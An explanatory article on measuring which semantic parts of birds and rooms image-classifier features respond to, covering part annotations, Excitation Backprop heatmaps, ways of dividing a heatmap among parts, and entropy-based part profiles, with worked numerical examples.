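# Measuring which semantic parts neural network features respond to across a dataset

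## What is a feature, what is a part, and what does it take to link them?

A neural network that classifies images computes many thousands of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the label. Interpretability researchers study how such networks work inside, and they try to find out what in an image each of these numbers responds to. A common answer is a part of an object. For example, one number might rise for beaks and another for wheels. To check such an answer, researchers need images in which people have marked the parts, and a way to measure how much of the number's response falls on each part.

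Someone studying a network trained to tell bird species apart might sort a collection of photographs by one of the network's internal numbers and find that the ten highest all show birds with red heads. They might then label that number "responds to heads" from those ten photographs alone. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) describes a similar real case. It explains a network's prediction of "European goldfinch" using two quantities, and names them "golden feather" and "red forehead" based on pictures of where each responds.

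Ten images of red-headed birds are consistent with several explanations of what a feature responds to. It could respond to heads of any colour, to red feathers anywhere on the body, or to the kind of branch these species sit on. Choosing among these explanations requires measuring where in each image the feature responds, whether it also responds there in the thousands of images nobody looked at, and how it responds when the head is brown.

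### Features and where they respond

A feature is any single quantity inside a model that can be measured for an image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an equally broad definition, in which a unit to be explained can be any function that turns the network's input into one number. Four kinds of feature are most common in work on parts.

The simplest feature is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

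A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the previous layer, applying the same weights at every position. This produces one value per position, and the grid of these values is the filter's activation map. Each value depends only on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied AlexNet, an early and widely copied network whose first-layer filters cover 11 by 11 pixels. By the fifth layer, the receptive field covers most of the object, so a high value shows that something within a large square of the image activated the filter but doesn't identify what it was.

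Prototypes come from networks built to be readable. In ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length. For each of the 49 cells the network computes the squared distance d² between cell and prototype, and converts it into a similarity,

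log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant, so that a close match gives a large value. The 49 similarities form the prototype's activation map, and the network passes on only the largest. On one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype for that species' head scores 3.954 and a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow 1.447. Chen and colleagues trained the network on species names alone, without part labels. That these prototypes stand for heads is a reading of the pictures, which is exactly the kind of reading that needs checking.

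The newest of the four is the latent of a sparse autoencoder. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder tries to pull these apart by rewriting a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of a large learned set. In the form that Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give, it takes a vector x from the model and computes

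z = σ(Wₑₙ꜀ᵀ(x − b)),  x̂ = W_decᵀz + b.

Here the W's are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each entry of z is one latent, and z has more entries than x. Training rewards a close reconstruction from few active latents. This objective has no term for parts, and the resulting latents can fail to match them. Klotz and colleagues describe how "striped belly" may split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports activation maps with holes inside the object that a latent should cover.

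Some features have no activation map, such as a neuron in a layer that mixes all positions together or a latent computed from a single vector for the whole image. Where a map exists, it is coarse. Researchers therefore use a heatmap, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the feature's value. Chen and colleagues make theirs by enlarging the activation map, so that each of the 49 cells spreads over roughly 32 by 32 pixels. Qi and colleagues, whose features come after the mixing layers, use an attribution method called Excitation Backprop, which distributes the feature's value back through the layers to the pixels.

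### What the part labels record

A part is a region of an object that people have a name for. The choice of parts and of their boundaries depends on the dataset.

Much of the work on birds uses CUB-200-2011. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species and had five online workers click on 15 parts in each, noting which ones were visible. The parts are the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, plus the left and right eyes, legs and wings. The dataset keeps the median click for each part. A point doesn't show how far a part extends, so anyone who wants to assign pixels to parts has to choose the borders themselves. *Aligned to the Object, not to the Image* (2018) adds that a single point sometimes marks a wing poorly, and that the five workers struggled to agree on where to put it.

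CUB also has no point called "head", which matters for the red-headed birds. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) assembles a head from seven points, namely the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) ties the description "head pattern" to the crown, forehead and nape only. A feature located on the beak would therefore count as being on the head under the first definition but not the second. Separately, Caltech warns on the dataset's page that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which most vision networks are first trained, so a network may already have trained on some of CUB's test images.

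Pixel masks, which outline each part, do record extent. PASCAL-Part has them for 10,103 training and validation images. Stanford's *pascal parts* page lists 13 labels for birds, including head, neck, beak and each eye, and suggests merging the small ones into "head" where a task calls for it. Boats have only a silhouette because they have no consistent set of parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues drew a box around each mask and compared filters with the boxes. Boxes are convenient, but one around a slanted leg includes a lot that isn't leg. They also point out that some parts, such as car door handles, aren't labeled, so a filter that fires on door handles gets no credit for it.

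He, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *PartImageNet*, outlined parts in about 24,000 images of 158 classes, but the parts are coarse. A bird has just five labels (head, body, wing, foot, tail), and an animal's horns count as head. They concede that no rule could make all annotators divide head from body in the same place. They also excluded images where an obstacle or odd viewpoint hid the parts, and images with more than one labelled object, so results on PartImageNet hold for fairly tidy photographs.

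Its successor, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers all 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet set, with 100 images per category and 406,364 masks in total. Its part lists come from the Wikidata knowledge base, or from volunteers where Wikidata had none. It labels a flatworm, which has no obvious parts, as a single part, so a feature that covers the entire animal would look perfectly confined to one part.

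Some methods find parts without human part labels. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* (2021) divides the birds in CUB into a preset number of regions, four in one set of experiments. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) learns parts from a classification task and drops the assumption of earlier methods that a part must be small and compact. The regions these methods find have no names, and they are derived from a network's own features, which makes it awkward to judge features against them. According to *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025), features from different parts are so similar that the discovered parts tend to have unstable meanings and borders. Human labels, despite their gaps, remain the reference for deciding whether a feature responds to something people would call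 a head.

### From one image to a comparison of features

With a heatmap on one side and part labels on the other, the measurement has four steps.

1. Locate the feature's response in one image, as a heatmap.
2. Divide the heatmap among the labelled parts. The share that a part receives is its part probability, and an extra context category takes whatever falls outside the object.
3. Average these shares over many images. The resulting list is the feature's part profile.
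4. Compare the feature with others, to see whether two of them respond to the same parts.

For the red-head feature, the profile might be 0.7 for the head points combined, 0.2 for the rest of the bird and 0.1 for context. Qi and colleagues applied these steps to CUB with five learned features per species, though in the last step they correlated the heatmaps instead of the profiles. Every step involves a choice that can change the numbers: the attribution method, the borders drawn around points, and the images included in the average.

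### Two questions that sound alike

"This feature responds to heads" can mean that when the feature fires, it fires on a head, or that when there is a head, the feature fires. The invented counts below are for a hypothetical collection of 1,000 bird photographs in which 950 heads are visible. They include every spot where a feature fires, with at most one spot per head.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
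|---|---|---|
| Spots where the feature fires | 60 | 3,000 |
| Spots that lie on a head | 57 | 900 |
| Visible heads | 950 | 950 |
| When it fires, is it on a head? | 57/60 = 95% | 900/3,000 = 30% |
| When there is a head, does it fire there? | 57/950 = 6% | 900/950 = 95% |

Feature A, the one with the red-headed top ten, almost never fires outside the head, but it fires on very few heads. If the collection holds 60 red heads and all 57 hits are among them, then "red head" scores 95% on both questions and is a better name than "head". Feature B fires on nearly every head, but also on many other things. Real networks show the same gap. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that AlexNet filters, alone or combined, covered more than half the instances of 71 out of 105 parts, but only 34 parts passed once firing in the wrong place counted against the filters.

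A part profile is relevant only to the first question. It records how a feature's response is distributed over the parts, so a head that the feature doesn't respond to has no effect on the profile.

Papers use "precision" and "recall" in opposite ways. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of heads, so precision is the fraction of the feature's activations that fall on heads, and recall is the fraction of heads that activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the verbal description as a predictor of the feature, which swaps the two terms. Their worked example shows why both fractions are needed. A neuron fires on pets, and the test set is two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" scores 1 on the first fraction, because everything that fires the neuron is an animal, and 0.5 on the second, because only half the animals fire it. "Dog" scores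 0.67 on the first and 1 on the second. Of the three descriptions, only "pet" scores 1 on both.

### Why a handful of pictures is not enough

Looking at the images that activate a feature most strongly addresses the first question for only a small fraction of the data, and doesn't address the second. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues objected in 2016 that claims about part detectors in networks rested mostly on "casual visual inspection" of few images. Oikarinen and colleagues later measured this weakness. They took descriptions of neurons and assigned each one to random extra inputs, doubling the number of inputs it applied to. This should lower a description's score, but the score that uses only highly activating inputs did not fall for any neuron.

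Weaker responses can also look different from the strongest ones. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), automatic descriptions fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but the top 1% and 5% begin to include concepts only loosely related to the description. Ten images are less than 0.1% of CUB's 11,788. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addresses this variation by splitting a neuron's activations into ranges and explaining each range separately.

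Cost explains some of the habit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people check one description of one neuron against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. They also measured an error rate of about 13% among the raters. Part labels spread the expense because the same annotations can be reused to test other features.

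Any image collection has ten images that activate a feature most strongly, even if the collection doesn't contain what the feature responds to best. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labels the same neurons using two image sets, and one neuron is labeled "pool table" with the first set and "airplane" with the second. Language models have the same problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the top sentences for one neuron strongly suggested song titles, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used sentences from a question-answering dataset instead.

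## How is a feature's response in one image divided among parts?

Qi and colleagues train a second, much smaller network, the explanation network, which compresses one layer of the classifier into a few numbers called x-features. They measure where in the image each x-feature responds, rather than where the classifier's own neurons respond. Their way of dividing a heatmap among parts works for any feature that has a heatmap.

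### The explanation network

On CUB, the classifier is VGG19, a standard 19-layer convolutional network. The layer to be compressed holds 4,096 numbers, each of which depends on the whole image. Each species gets its own explanation network with five x-features, whose weighted sum has to reproduce the classifier's score for that species. Adding more x-features didn't help, because the extra ones ended up with a weight of zero.

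Reproducing the score isn't enough, since a single x-feature could simply copy it, which would be perfectly accurate and explain nothing. Training therefore minimises three main terms together:

mean (v·E − ŷ)² + β · mean log(1 + q·Qₖ) + η · mean cos²(Eₗ, Eₘ).

In the left term, ŷ is the classifier's score, E is the list of x-features and v holds their weights. In the middle term, Qₖ is the average squared error when the network reconstructs the k-th of the 4,096 numbers from the x-features. The logarithm makes the reconstruction sparse. With q = 1, reducing an error from 1 to 0 lowers the logarithm by 0.69, but reducing one from 10 to 9 lowers it by only 0.10, so training favors reconstructing some of the numbers well and leaving larger errors in the rest. The right term compares pairs of x-features over the training images and is large when the values of one are roughly a multiple of the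 values of the other. β and η set how much the middle and right terms count.

The right-hand term penalises overlap in the x-features' values and does not depend on their locations. Two x-features that both respond to the head, but in different images, incur almost no penalty. Whether x-features occupy different parts therefore has to be measured after training.

The copies are accurate. On test images, the reproduced score was off by 0.17 on average, for scores that usually lie between 0 and 50, and substituting it for the original almost never changed the predicted species. But an accurate x-feature can stand for more than one thing. Qi and colleagues found an x-feature that responded to the red spot on the head of male downy woodpeckers and to stripes on the head and body of females, which lack the spot. The measurement therefore has to start with single images.

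### From x-feature to heatmap

The heatmap of each x-feature comes from Excitation Backprop, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced. The calculation is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the feature and moves down through the network layer by layer. From neuron i, the walk moves to one of the neurons that feed into it, and it picks neuron j with probability

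P(j | i) = aⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ.

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to i, and the sum includes only connections with nonnegative weights. Suppose three neurons feed into the feature, with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, 1 and −1. Activation times weight is 1 for both positive connections, so the walk goes to each of those neurons with probability one half. It never goes to the third neuron, which is the most active, because that connection's weight is negative.

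A neuron's total probability is the sum over all the ways of reaching it, P(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i)P(i). Zhang and colleagues stop the walk at a convolutional layer, add up the probabilities of all filters at each position, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Stopping at a higher layer gives a coarser map. In GoogleNet, another standard network, the three layers they compared had 56, 14 and 7 positions along the shorter side, so on a 224-pixel image each position is 4, 16 or 32 pixels wide.

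Because the heatmap ignores negative weights, it can't show when a feature is high partly because, for example, the image contains no red patch. A red patch would lower the feature through a connection with a negative weight.

Qi and colleagues use the contrastive version of the method. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" also covers the zebra. Zhang and colleagues therefore construct an opposite unit, "non-elephant", by reversing the sign of every weight that feeds into the elephant unit. They subtract the opposite unit's map from the plain map and set negative values to zero, which leaves mostly the elephant.

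Contrastive maps were better than plain ones at pointing to objects but worse at outlining them. In one test, the highest point of the map had to fall on a named object in a cluttered photograph. With the 16-layer network VGG16, the contrastive version succeeded in 66.8% of difficult cases and the plain version in 55.1%. In a second test, which required a box around the main object, the contrastive version failed 57.0% of the time and the plain version 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most discriminative part of an object. A part measurement built on it therefore probably makes features look more confined than they are.

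Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the heatmaps from Excitation Backprop and several related methods don't depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps of this kind represent the input information a network uses, not how much each input matters. Both papers give reasons not to read the heatmap as a map of causes, but the arithmetic that follows is the same for any heatmap.

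### From heatmap to part probability

Write C(x) for the value of the heatmap at pixel x. Dividing by the sum over the whole image gives each pixel's share:

P(pixel x | feature) = C(x) / Σ C.

*Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) notes that the plain version of Excitation Backprop preserves the sum of the probabilities from layer to layer, so dividing its heatmaps by their totals would change little. The contrastive version needs this step because it subtracts one map from another. If both maps sum to 1, their difference sums to 0, and the values left after removing the negative ones can have any total between 0 and 1. Dividing by this total brings every heatmap to the same scale, including the faint ones left when the feature and its opposite barely differed.

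The division also removes the feature's strength. In the goldfinch example, "golden feather" contributed 63.1 to the classifier's score and "red forehead" contributed 15.2, yet each heatmap sums to 1.

The next ingredient is P(part | pixel), which states how far a pixel belongs to a given part. Multiplying the two and summing over pixels gives the part probability:

P(part | feature) = Σₓ P(part | pixel x) · P(pixel x | feature).

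This assumes that the part a pixel belongs to doesn't depend on the feature being measured, which is reasonable when people drew the labels. The division among parts then depends on how P(part | pixel) is defined. CUB marks each part with only one point, so Qi and colleagues had to construct this distribution.

The simplest definition assigns only the labelled pixel to the part, so the part's score is the heatmap's value at that pixel. In tests, this was reasonable for small parts such as the beak. It failed for wings because the label is in the middle of the wing and the x-features responded mainly to its edges. A feature could respond to the whole outline of a wing and still get a wing score near zero.

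They therefore assigned every pixel in the bird's bounding box to the nearest labelled point, which divides the box into 15 regions (a Voronoi diagram). They preferred this to automatic segmentation, which would have introduced its own errors. The regions also include heat that falls slightly outside the bird, as often happens with blurred maps.

However, wings and tails now always scored much higher than beaks and eyes, and the regions contained a lot of background far from any label. To counter this, Qi and colleagues weighted each pixel by its distance d from the labelled point, normalised to lie between 0 and 1:

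P(part | pixel) = 1 − d inside the part's region, and 0 outside it.

All heat outside the bounding box goes into a sixteenth category, context. A high context value is taken as a sign that the feature uses the surroundings instead of the bird. But this category leaves out any surroundings inside the box. If a bird sits on a branch, the piece of branch between its feet and tail is usually inside the box, so a feature that responds to branches would be counted as responding to the legs and tail.

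### A worked example

Take an invented heatmap with heat at only five places. In the beak region, a share of 0.4 is at the labelled point and 0.3 is at distance 0.5. In the wing region, 0.1 is at the labelled point and 0.1 at distance 0.5. The remaining 0.1 is outside the box and counts in full as context. The weighted values are

beak: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55,
wing: 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15,
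context: 0.10.

The parts' raw values add up to 0.80. Only half the heat of a pixel at distance 0.5 counts towards its own part, and the other half isn't assigned to any part, so the beak loses 0.15 and the wing loses 0.05. The raw values sum to 1 only if all the heat inside the box lies exactly on labelled points. Dividing each value by 0.80 converts them back into shares that sum to 1.

| Rule | Beak | Wing | Context | Sum |
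|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the heatmap at the labelled points | 0.40 | 0.10 | none | 0.50 |
| Nearest-point regions, no distance weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Nearest-point regions with distance weight | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.6875 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 1.00 |

Qi and colleagues rescale once, after averaging over images, when they compute the entropy of the part profile.

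In this image the distance weight makes little difference after rescaling, because both parts lose a similar fraction of their heat. It matters more for a feature on the edge of the wing. Suppose 0.7 of the heat is in the wing region at distance 0.8, 0.2 is on the beak point and 0.1 is outside the box. The wing gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the beak 0.20 and context 0.10. After rescaling, these become 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23, so the beak gets the largest share even though most of the heat was on the wing. The distance weight brings back some of the problem with wing edges that the regions were meant to solve. Context more than doubles because it is the only category without a distance discount.

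### Other ways to assign pixels to parts

If people have outlined the parts, P(part | pixel) can be 1 inside a part's outline and 0 elsewhere. The part probability is then the sum of the heat inside the outline. Qi and colleagues did this in their second experiment, on photographs of ten kinds of rooms from Places365, a scene recognition dataset. They took the outlines of beds, lamps and other objects from a companion dataset, ADE20K. This method needs no distance weights, and if the outlines don't overlap, the only missing heat is on unlabelled pixels.

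Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, also used part outlines, from PartImageNet and PASCAL-Part, to score heatmaps for a network's predictions. They turn each heatmap into a mask by keeping the pixels above half of its normalised range. For each part they compute R, the fraction of the part that the mask covers, and P, the fraction of the mask that lies anywhere on the object. The part's score is 2PR/(P + R). These scores aren't shares, because a mask that covers the whole bird and nothing else gives every part a score of 1. The background also gets a score, which is high when the heatmap stays off the background, whereas a high context value in the method of Qi and colleagues means that the heatmap is active there.

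Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, use only the peak of a prototype's activation map. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on its highest value, and record whether the labelled point for each of CUB's 15 parts is inside the box. They later compute the consistency score from these 15 yes-or-no values. For the invented image above, beak would be "yes", and wing would be "yes" only if its point was within 36 pixels of the peak horizontally and vertically. The rest of the map has no effect, so if a prototype has two almost equal peaks, on the head and on the tail, the method records only the higher one.

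A fourth option is to let a network find the regions. *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (Huang and Li, 2020) trains a classifier that learns one vector per part and compares the features at each position with all of these vectors. Each position gets membership values that sum to 1 over the parts, so they can serve as P(part | pixel) without rescaling.

*PARTICUL* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2022) uses similar part detectors but normalises their outputs over positions instead of parts. Each detector's map sums to 1 across the image, so it gives the probability of each position given the part, P(pixel | part). To use these maps in the formula, one has to divide each detector's value at a pixel by the sum of all detectors' values there, which treats all parts as equally common.

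### Large parts and small parts

If a heatmap has the same value at every pixel, the feature responds equally strongly everywhere, so any difference between its part probabilities comes from the method. Summing the heatmap inside each part's outline gives each part a share in proportion to its area, so the feature appears to respond more to wings than to eyes.

The distance weights of Qi and colleagues reduce this bias less than one might expect. Their 2017 algorithm scales distances to between 0 and 1 but does not specify whether each region has its own scale. Suppose the wing and eye regions are circles with radii of 30 and 10 pixels, each centred on its labelled point, so the wing has nine times the area. If the farthest pixel of each region has distance 1, the average weight is one third in both, and a uniform heatmap still gives the wing nine times as much as the eye. With a common scale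 of 60 pixels, the average weights are 0.67 for the wing and 0.89 for the eye, and the wing gets 6.75 times as much. The weights are more useful for reducing the contribution of background in the far corners of a region.

Tursun and colleagues' score has the opposite tendency because it measures each part against its own area. If a uniform heatmap covers all 200 pixels of a beak and 400 of a wing's 4,000 pixels, the wing gets two thirds of the heat and the beak one third. Coverage is 1 for the beak and 0.1 for the wing, and the combined scores are 1 and 0.18.

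Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they used heatmaps to find the region of a photograph that a phrase refers to. They scored each candidate region by dividing its heat by its area raised to the power γ, and tuned γ between 0 and 1. In the beak and wing example, the wing scores twice as high as the beak when γ = 0, but the beak scores about 2.2 times as high as the wing when γ = 0.5 and 10 times as high when γ = 1. The best γ for their contrastive maps was 0.5 with one set of candidate regions and 0.25 with another, so there is no single correct adjustment for size.

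For a part profile, the plain share is the easiest to interpret because it shows where the response lies, but it needs a baseline. A wing share of 0.4 is evidence of a preference for wings only if a uniform heatmap on the same images would give a clearly lower share.

The window's fixed size causes different problems. A prototype can peak at the tip of a long wing, more than 36 pixels from the wing's labelled point. The method then misses the wing and may record no part at all. The window covers about a tenth of the area of the images that ProtoPNet takes, so it may contain only the eye and beak of a bird that fills the frame, but most of the body of a distant one.

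### Crowded labels and blur

On a bird seen from the side, six of CUB's seven head points are visible, and their nearest-point regions are small and adjacent. A feature that responds evenly to the whole head therefore has its heat split six ways, while a feature that responds to the whole tail keeps its heat in one region. The tail feature looks more specific, but only because CUB has a single label for the tail. Adding up the six values corrects this for questions about the whole head, but doesn't show whether a feature responds to the crown or the forehead if the heatmap is too coarse to separate them.

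Qi and colleagues acknowledge that x-features often fall on several small parts just because the heatmap is blurry. Labels cause a similar problem in their room photographs. When an x-feature responds to a bed, its heat can fall on areas labeled "bed", "blanket", "comforter", "cushion", "pillow" or "sheet". If each pixel has one label, the bed's heat is split among these labels. If outlines overlap, the same heat is counted several times and the raw values can sum to more than 1.

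The window method favours prototypes that respond where points are close together. One box on the head can contain all six points, and each counts as a full "yes". If the peak shifts slightly, one point may fall outside the box while the others stay in. A head prototype therefore has several chances to keep at least one label from image to image, while a tail prototype has only one.

Blur affects summed outlines the most. Each cell of ProtoPNet's activation map covers about 1,000 image pixels. If a prototype is active only in the cell that contains the beak, and the beak covers 200 of those pixels, the beak's share is about 0.2. The rest goes to the face and the background, even if the prototype responds only to beaks. Nearest-point regions are less affected because they count background next to the beak as beak, although the distance weight reduces its contribution. The window tolerates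 a shift of about one cell in any direction.

The choice of attribution method can matter as much as the assignment rule. Tursun and colleagues changed only the method that produced the heatmaps, keeping the network and the outlines fixed. For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, the median part score on PartImageNet was 0.63 with Score-CAM, 0.61 with Grad-CAM, 0.52 with RISE and 0.37 with Guided Backpropagation. The order varied by object, and RISE scored highest on aeroplanes. Overlap with human outlines can't show which heatmap is right, because nobody knows how much a real network relies on each part. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. The change in the network's output when a part is removed gives a reference value for how much the network relies on that part.

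Discovered regions avoid the problem of crowded labels because the regions are few, but they can merge parts that people keep separate. Huang and Li used five part vectors on CUB and described the resulting regions as beak and legs, head, wings and tail, and body. A beak feature and a leg feature would get the same part probabilities because the beak and legs share a region. The regions are also imprecise. When Huang and Li predicted CUB's labelled points from the centres of the regions, the average error was 11.5% of the size of the bounding box, or about 23 pixels for a box 200 pixels across. That error is small enough to tell a head from a tail, but too large to tell a crown from a forehead.

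The detectors of Xu-Darme and colleagues show how strongly such methods concentrate on the head. Without a penalty for overlap, all of their detectors on CUB converged on the head. With the penalty, six detectors scored 0.87 on a measure of separation that is 1 when no two overlap and 0.17 when all coincide, but several still clustered around the head. People also still have to name the detectors by looking at pictures, which part labels were supposed to make unnecessary, and the paper describes one detector as "probably" a leg detector.

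### Hidden parts

A bird seen from the side has one visible eye, and its legs may be behind leaves. The nearest-point algorithm has no separate step for hidden parts, so if a hidden part has no point, the regions of neighbouring parts expand to cover its area. The algorithm then assigns heat on the leaves in front of the legs to the belly or the tail, and counts it as a response to the bird. Outlines handle this better, because a hidden part has no pixels and heat on the leaves falls outside every part.

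Huang and colleagues' list has a "no" for a hidden leg, just as it does for a visible leg that the prototype didn't respond to. A prototype that responds to the legs whenever they are visible can therefore look unreliable on a species whose legs are often hidden by foliage in photos.

Discovered regions may mark a part that the image does not show. Huang and Li train their network on the assumption that, on CUB, every part occurs in nearly every image. This pushes the network to assign some pixels to each part whether or not it is visible. The maps of Xu-Darme and colleagues always sum to 1, so a leg detector highlights some location even in a photograph without legs.

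Xu-Darme and colleagues handle this with a separate confidence value. Before normalising the map, they compare the detector's highest raw score in the image with a normal distribution fitted to its scores on the training images. A score near the bottom of that distribution suggests that the part is hidden. In their test, the leg detector's raw scores were clearly lower on 2,080 CUB images annotated as having no visible legs than on the training images overall. In some of the 2,080 images where the detector was confident, the legs were visible and the annotation was wrong.

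## How are many images combined into one part profile?

Part probabilities from a single photograph depend heavily on that photograph. A feature may have 0.8 of its heat on the head in one picture and 0.3 in the next, where the bird is facing away. To describe the feature itself, Qi and colleagues average the part probabilities over a set of M images, one part at a time:

S̄(part) = (1/M) · Σₘ P(part | feature, image m).

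The resulting list is the part profile. On CUB it has 16 entries, for the 15 labelled parts and context. The distance weight removes some of the heat, so the entries add up to less than 1, and Qi and colleagues divide each by their total:

r(part) = S̄(part) / Σ S̄.

Rescaling before averaging gives a slightly different result from rescaling afterward. The two invented heatmaps from the previous section, one mostly on the beak and one mostly on the edge of the wing, show why.

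| | Beak | Wing | Context | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak image, raw values | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Wing-edge image, raw values | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Average first, then rescale | 0.605 | 0.234 | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Rescale each image, then average | 0.571 | 0.253 | 0.176 | 1.000 |

Averaging the images before rescaling gives the beak image 1.8 times the weight of the other image (0.80 against 0.44), only because more of its heat lies close to a labelled point. There is no good reason for that weighting. Rescaling each image before averaging gives them equal weight.

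### Locality and the effective number of parts

Locality is the entropy of the rescaled profile:

H = −Σ r(part) · log r(part).

Locality is 0 if all the heat is on one part. With natural logarithms, it has a maximum of ln 16 = 2.77, when the heat is spread evenly over all 16 categories. A low locality means a confined feature, which is the reverse of what the name suggests.

Entropy values between these extremes are hard to picture. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they use entropy to measure the diversity of species in a habitat. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, recommends asking how many equally common species would give the same entropy. If D parts each get a share of 1/D, the entropy is H = −D · (1/D) · ln(1/D) = ln D, so the effective number of parts is D = exp(H). The averaged profile in the third row of the table has an entropy of 0.94 and an effective number of 2.6,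 so the feature is about as spread out as one that divides its heat evenly over two or three parts.

Effective numbers, unlike entropies, can be compared as ratios. Going from 8 equal parts to 16 doubles the effective number but raises the entropy only from 2.08 to 2.77.

The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. Qi and colleagues write "log" without specifying the base, but they probably mean the natural logarithm, which is the usual convention in machine learning and the default in most numerical software. It can't be base 10, because 16 categories could then never score above 1.20, and their scores are all higher. Base 2 would allow scores up to 4, so the scores alone don't rule it out. The order of the methods is the same for any base.

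### Results on birds and rooms

Qi and colleagues published their full results in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They compared the x-features for CUB's 200 species with three alternatives. The first was a plain network that also compresses the layer into a few features but doesn't have to reconstruct it. The second was a single heatmap of the classifier's score for the species. The third was the layer's own 4,096 units, with a separate heatmap for each.

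| Source of the heatmaps | Locality | Effective parts, natural log | Effective parts, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-features | 1.97 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Features of a plain network | 2.44 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| One heatmap of the output | 2.57 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The layer's own units | 1.97 | 7.2 | 3.9 |

These localities are averages over many features. The exponential of an average entropy is a geometric mean, so 7.2 is a typical number of parts, and individual features can respond to many more or fewer.

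Qi and colleagues got similar figures in an earlier run on 30 randomly chosen species. In that run, they also tested a stacked autoencoder, which reconstructs the whole layer without the sparsity term. Its locality was 2.15, between the plain network's 2.31 and the x-features' 1.97, so reconstruction and sparsity both seem to help confine the features.

The comparison with the single heatmap is less impressive than it looks. Entropy is concave, so a mixture never has lower entropy than the average of its components. The classifier's score is nearly a weighted sum of the x-features, so its heatmap should be roughly a mixture of theirs. If so, almost any split of that heatmap into five pieces would lower the average entropy. The plain network is a fairer comparison because it also has several features per species, and its profiles covered about 60% more parts than the x-features' profiles.

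The five x-features stand in for the layer's 4,096 units and are about as spread out across parts as those units, so they can't be credited with separating the parts better. Qi and colleagues conclude that the x-features are close to the limit of what can be separated at this layer, since many of its units already respond to several parts. They planned to try earlier convolutional layers.

Seven parts is a lot for a feature that is supposed to represent one thing. The number is high partly because many of the part labels are crowded together on the head. A feature that responds evenly to the whole head of a bird seen from the side has an effective number of 6, even with no heat on the body.

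On the room photographs of Places365, the gap almost disappeared. The x-features scored 2.72 against a baseline of 2.76, equivalent to 15.2 and 15.8 effective labels. Qi and colleagues attribute the high values to the hundreds of object labels in that dataset. If a feature responds only to beds but its heat is spread evenly over six bedding labels, its locality is ln 6 = 1.79 instead of 0. The scores for rooms and birds also aren't on a common scale, because fifteen labels out of several hundred is a smaller fraction than seven out of sixteen but gives a higher entropy.

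Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is far from perfect and expected it to "struggle at features that do not represent a single part". For example, a feature that responds only to yellow feathers may be easy to understand, but it would get a high locality because yellow feathers can cover most of a goldfinch.

### The human study

Automatic scores are useful because small changes in the settings can produce thousands of explanations, too many for people to judge. Qi and colleagues also ran a study with 30 participants to test whether x-features help people understand a classifier.

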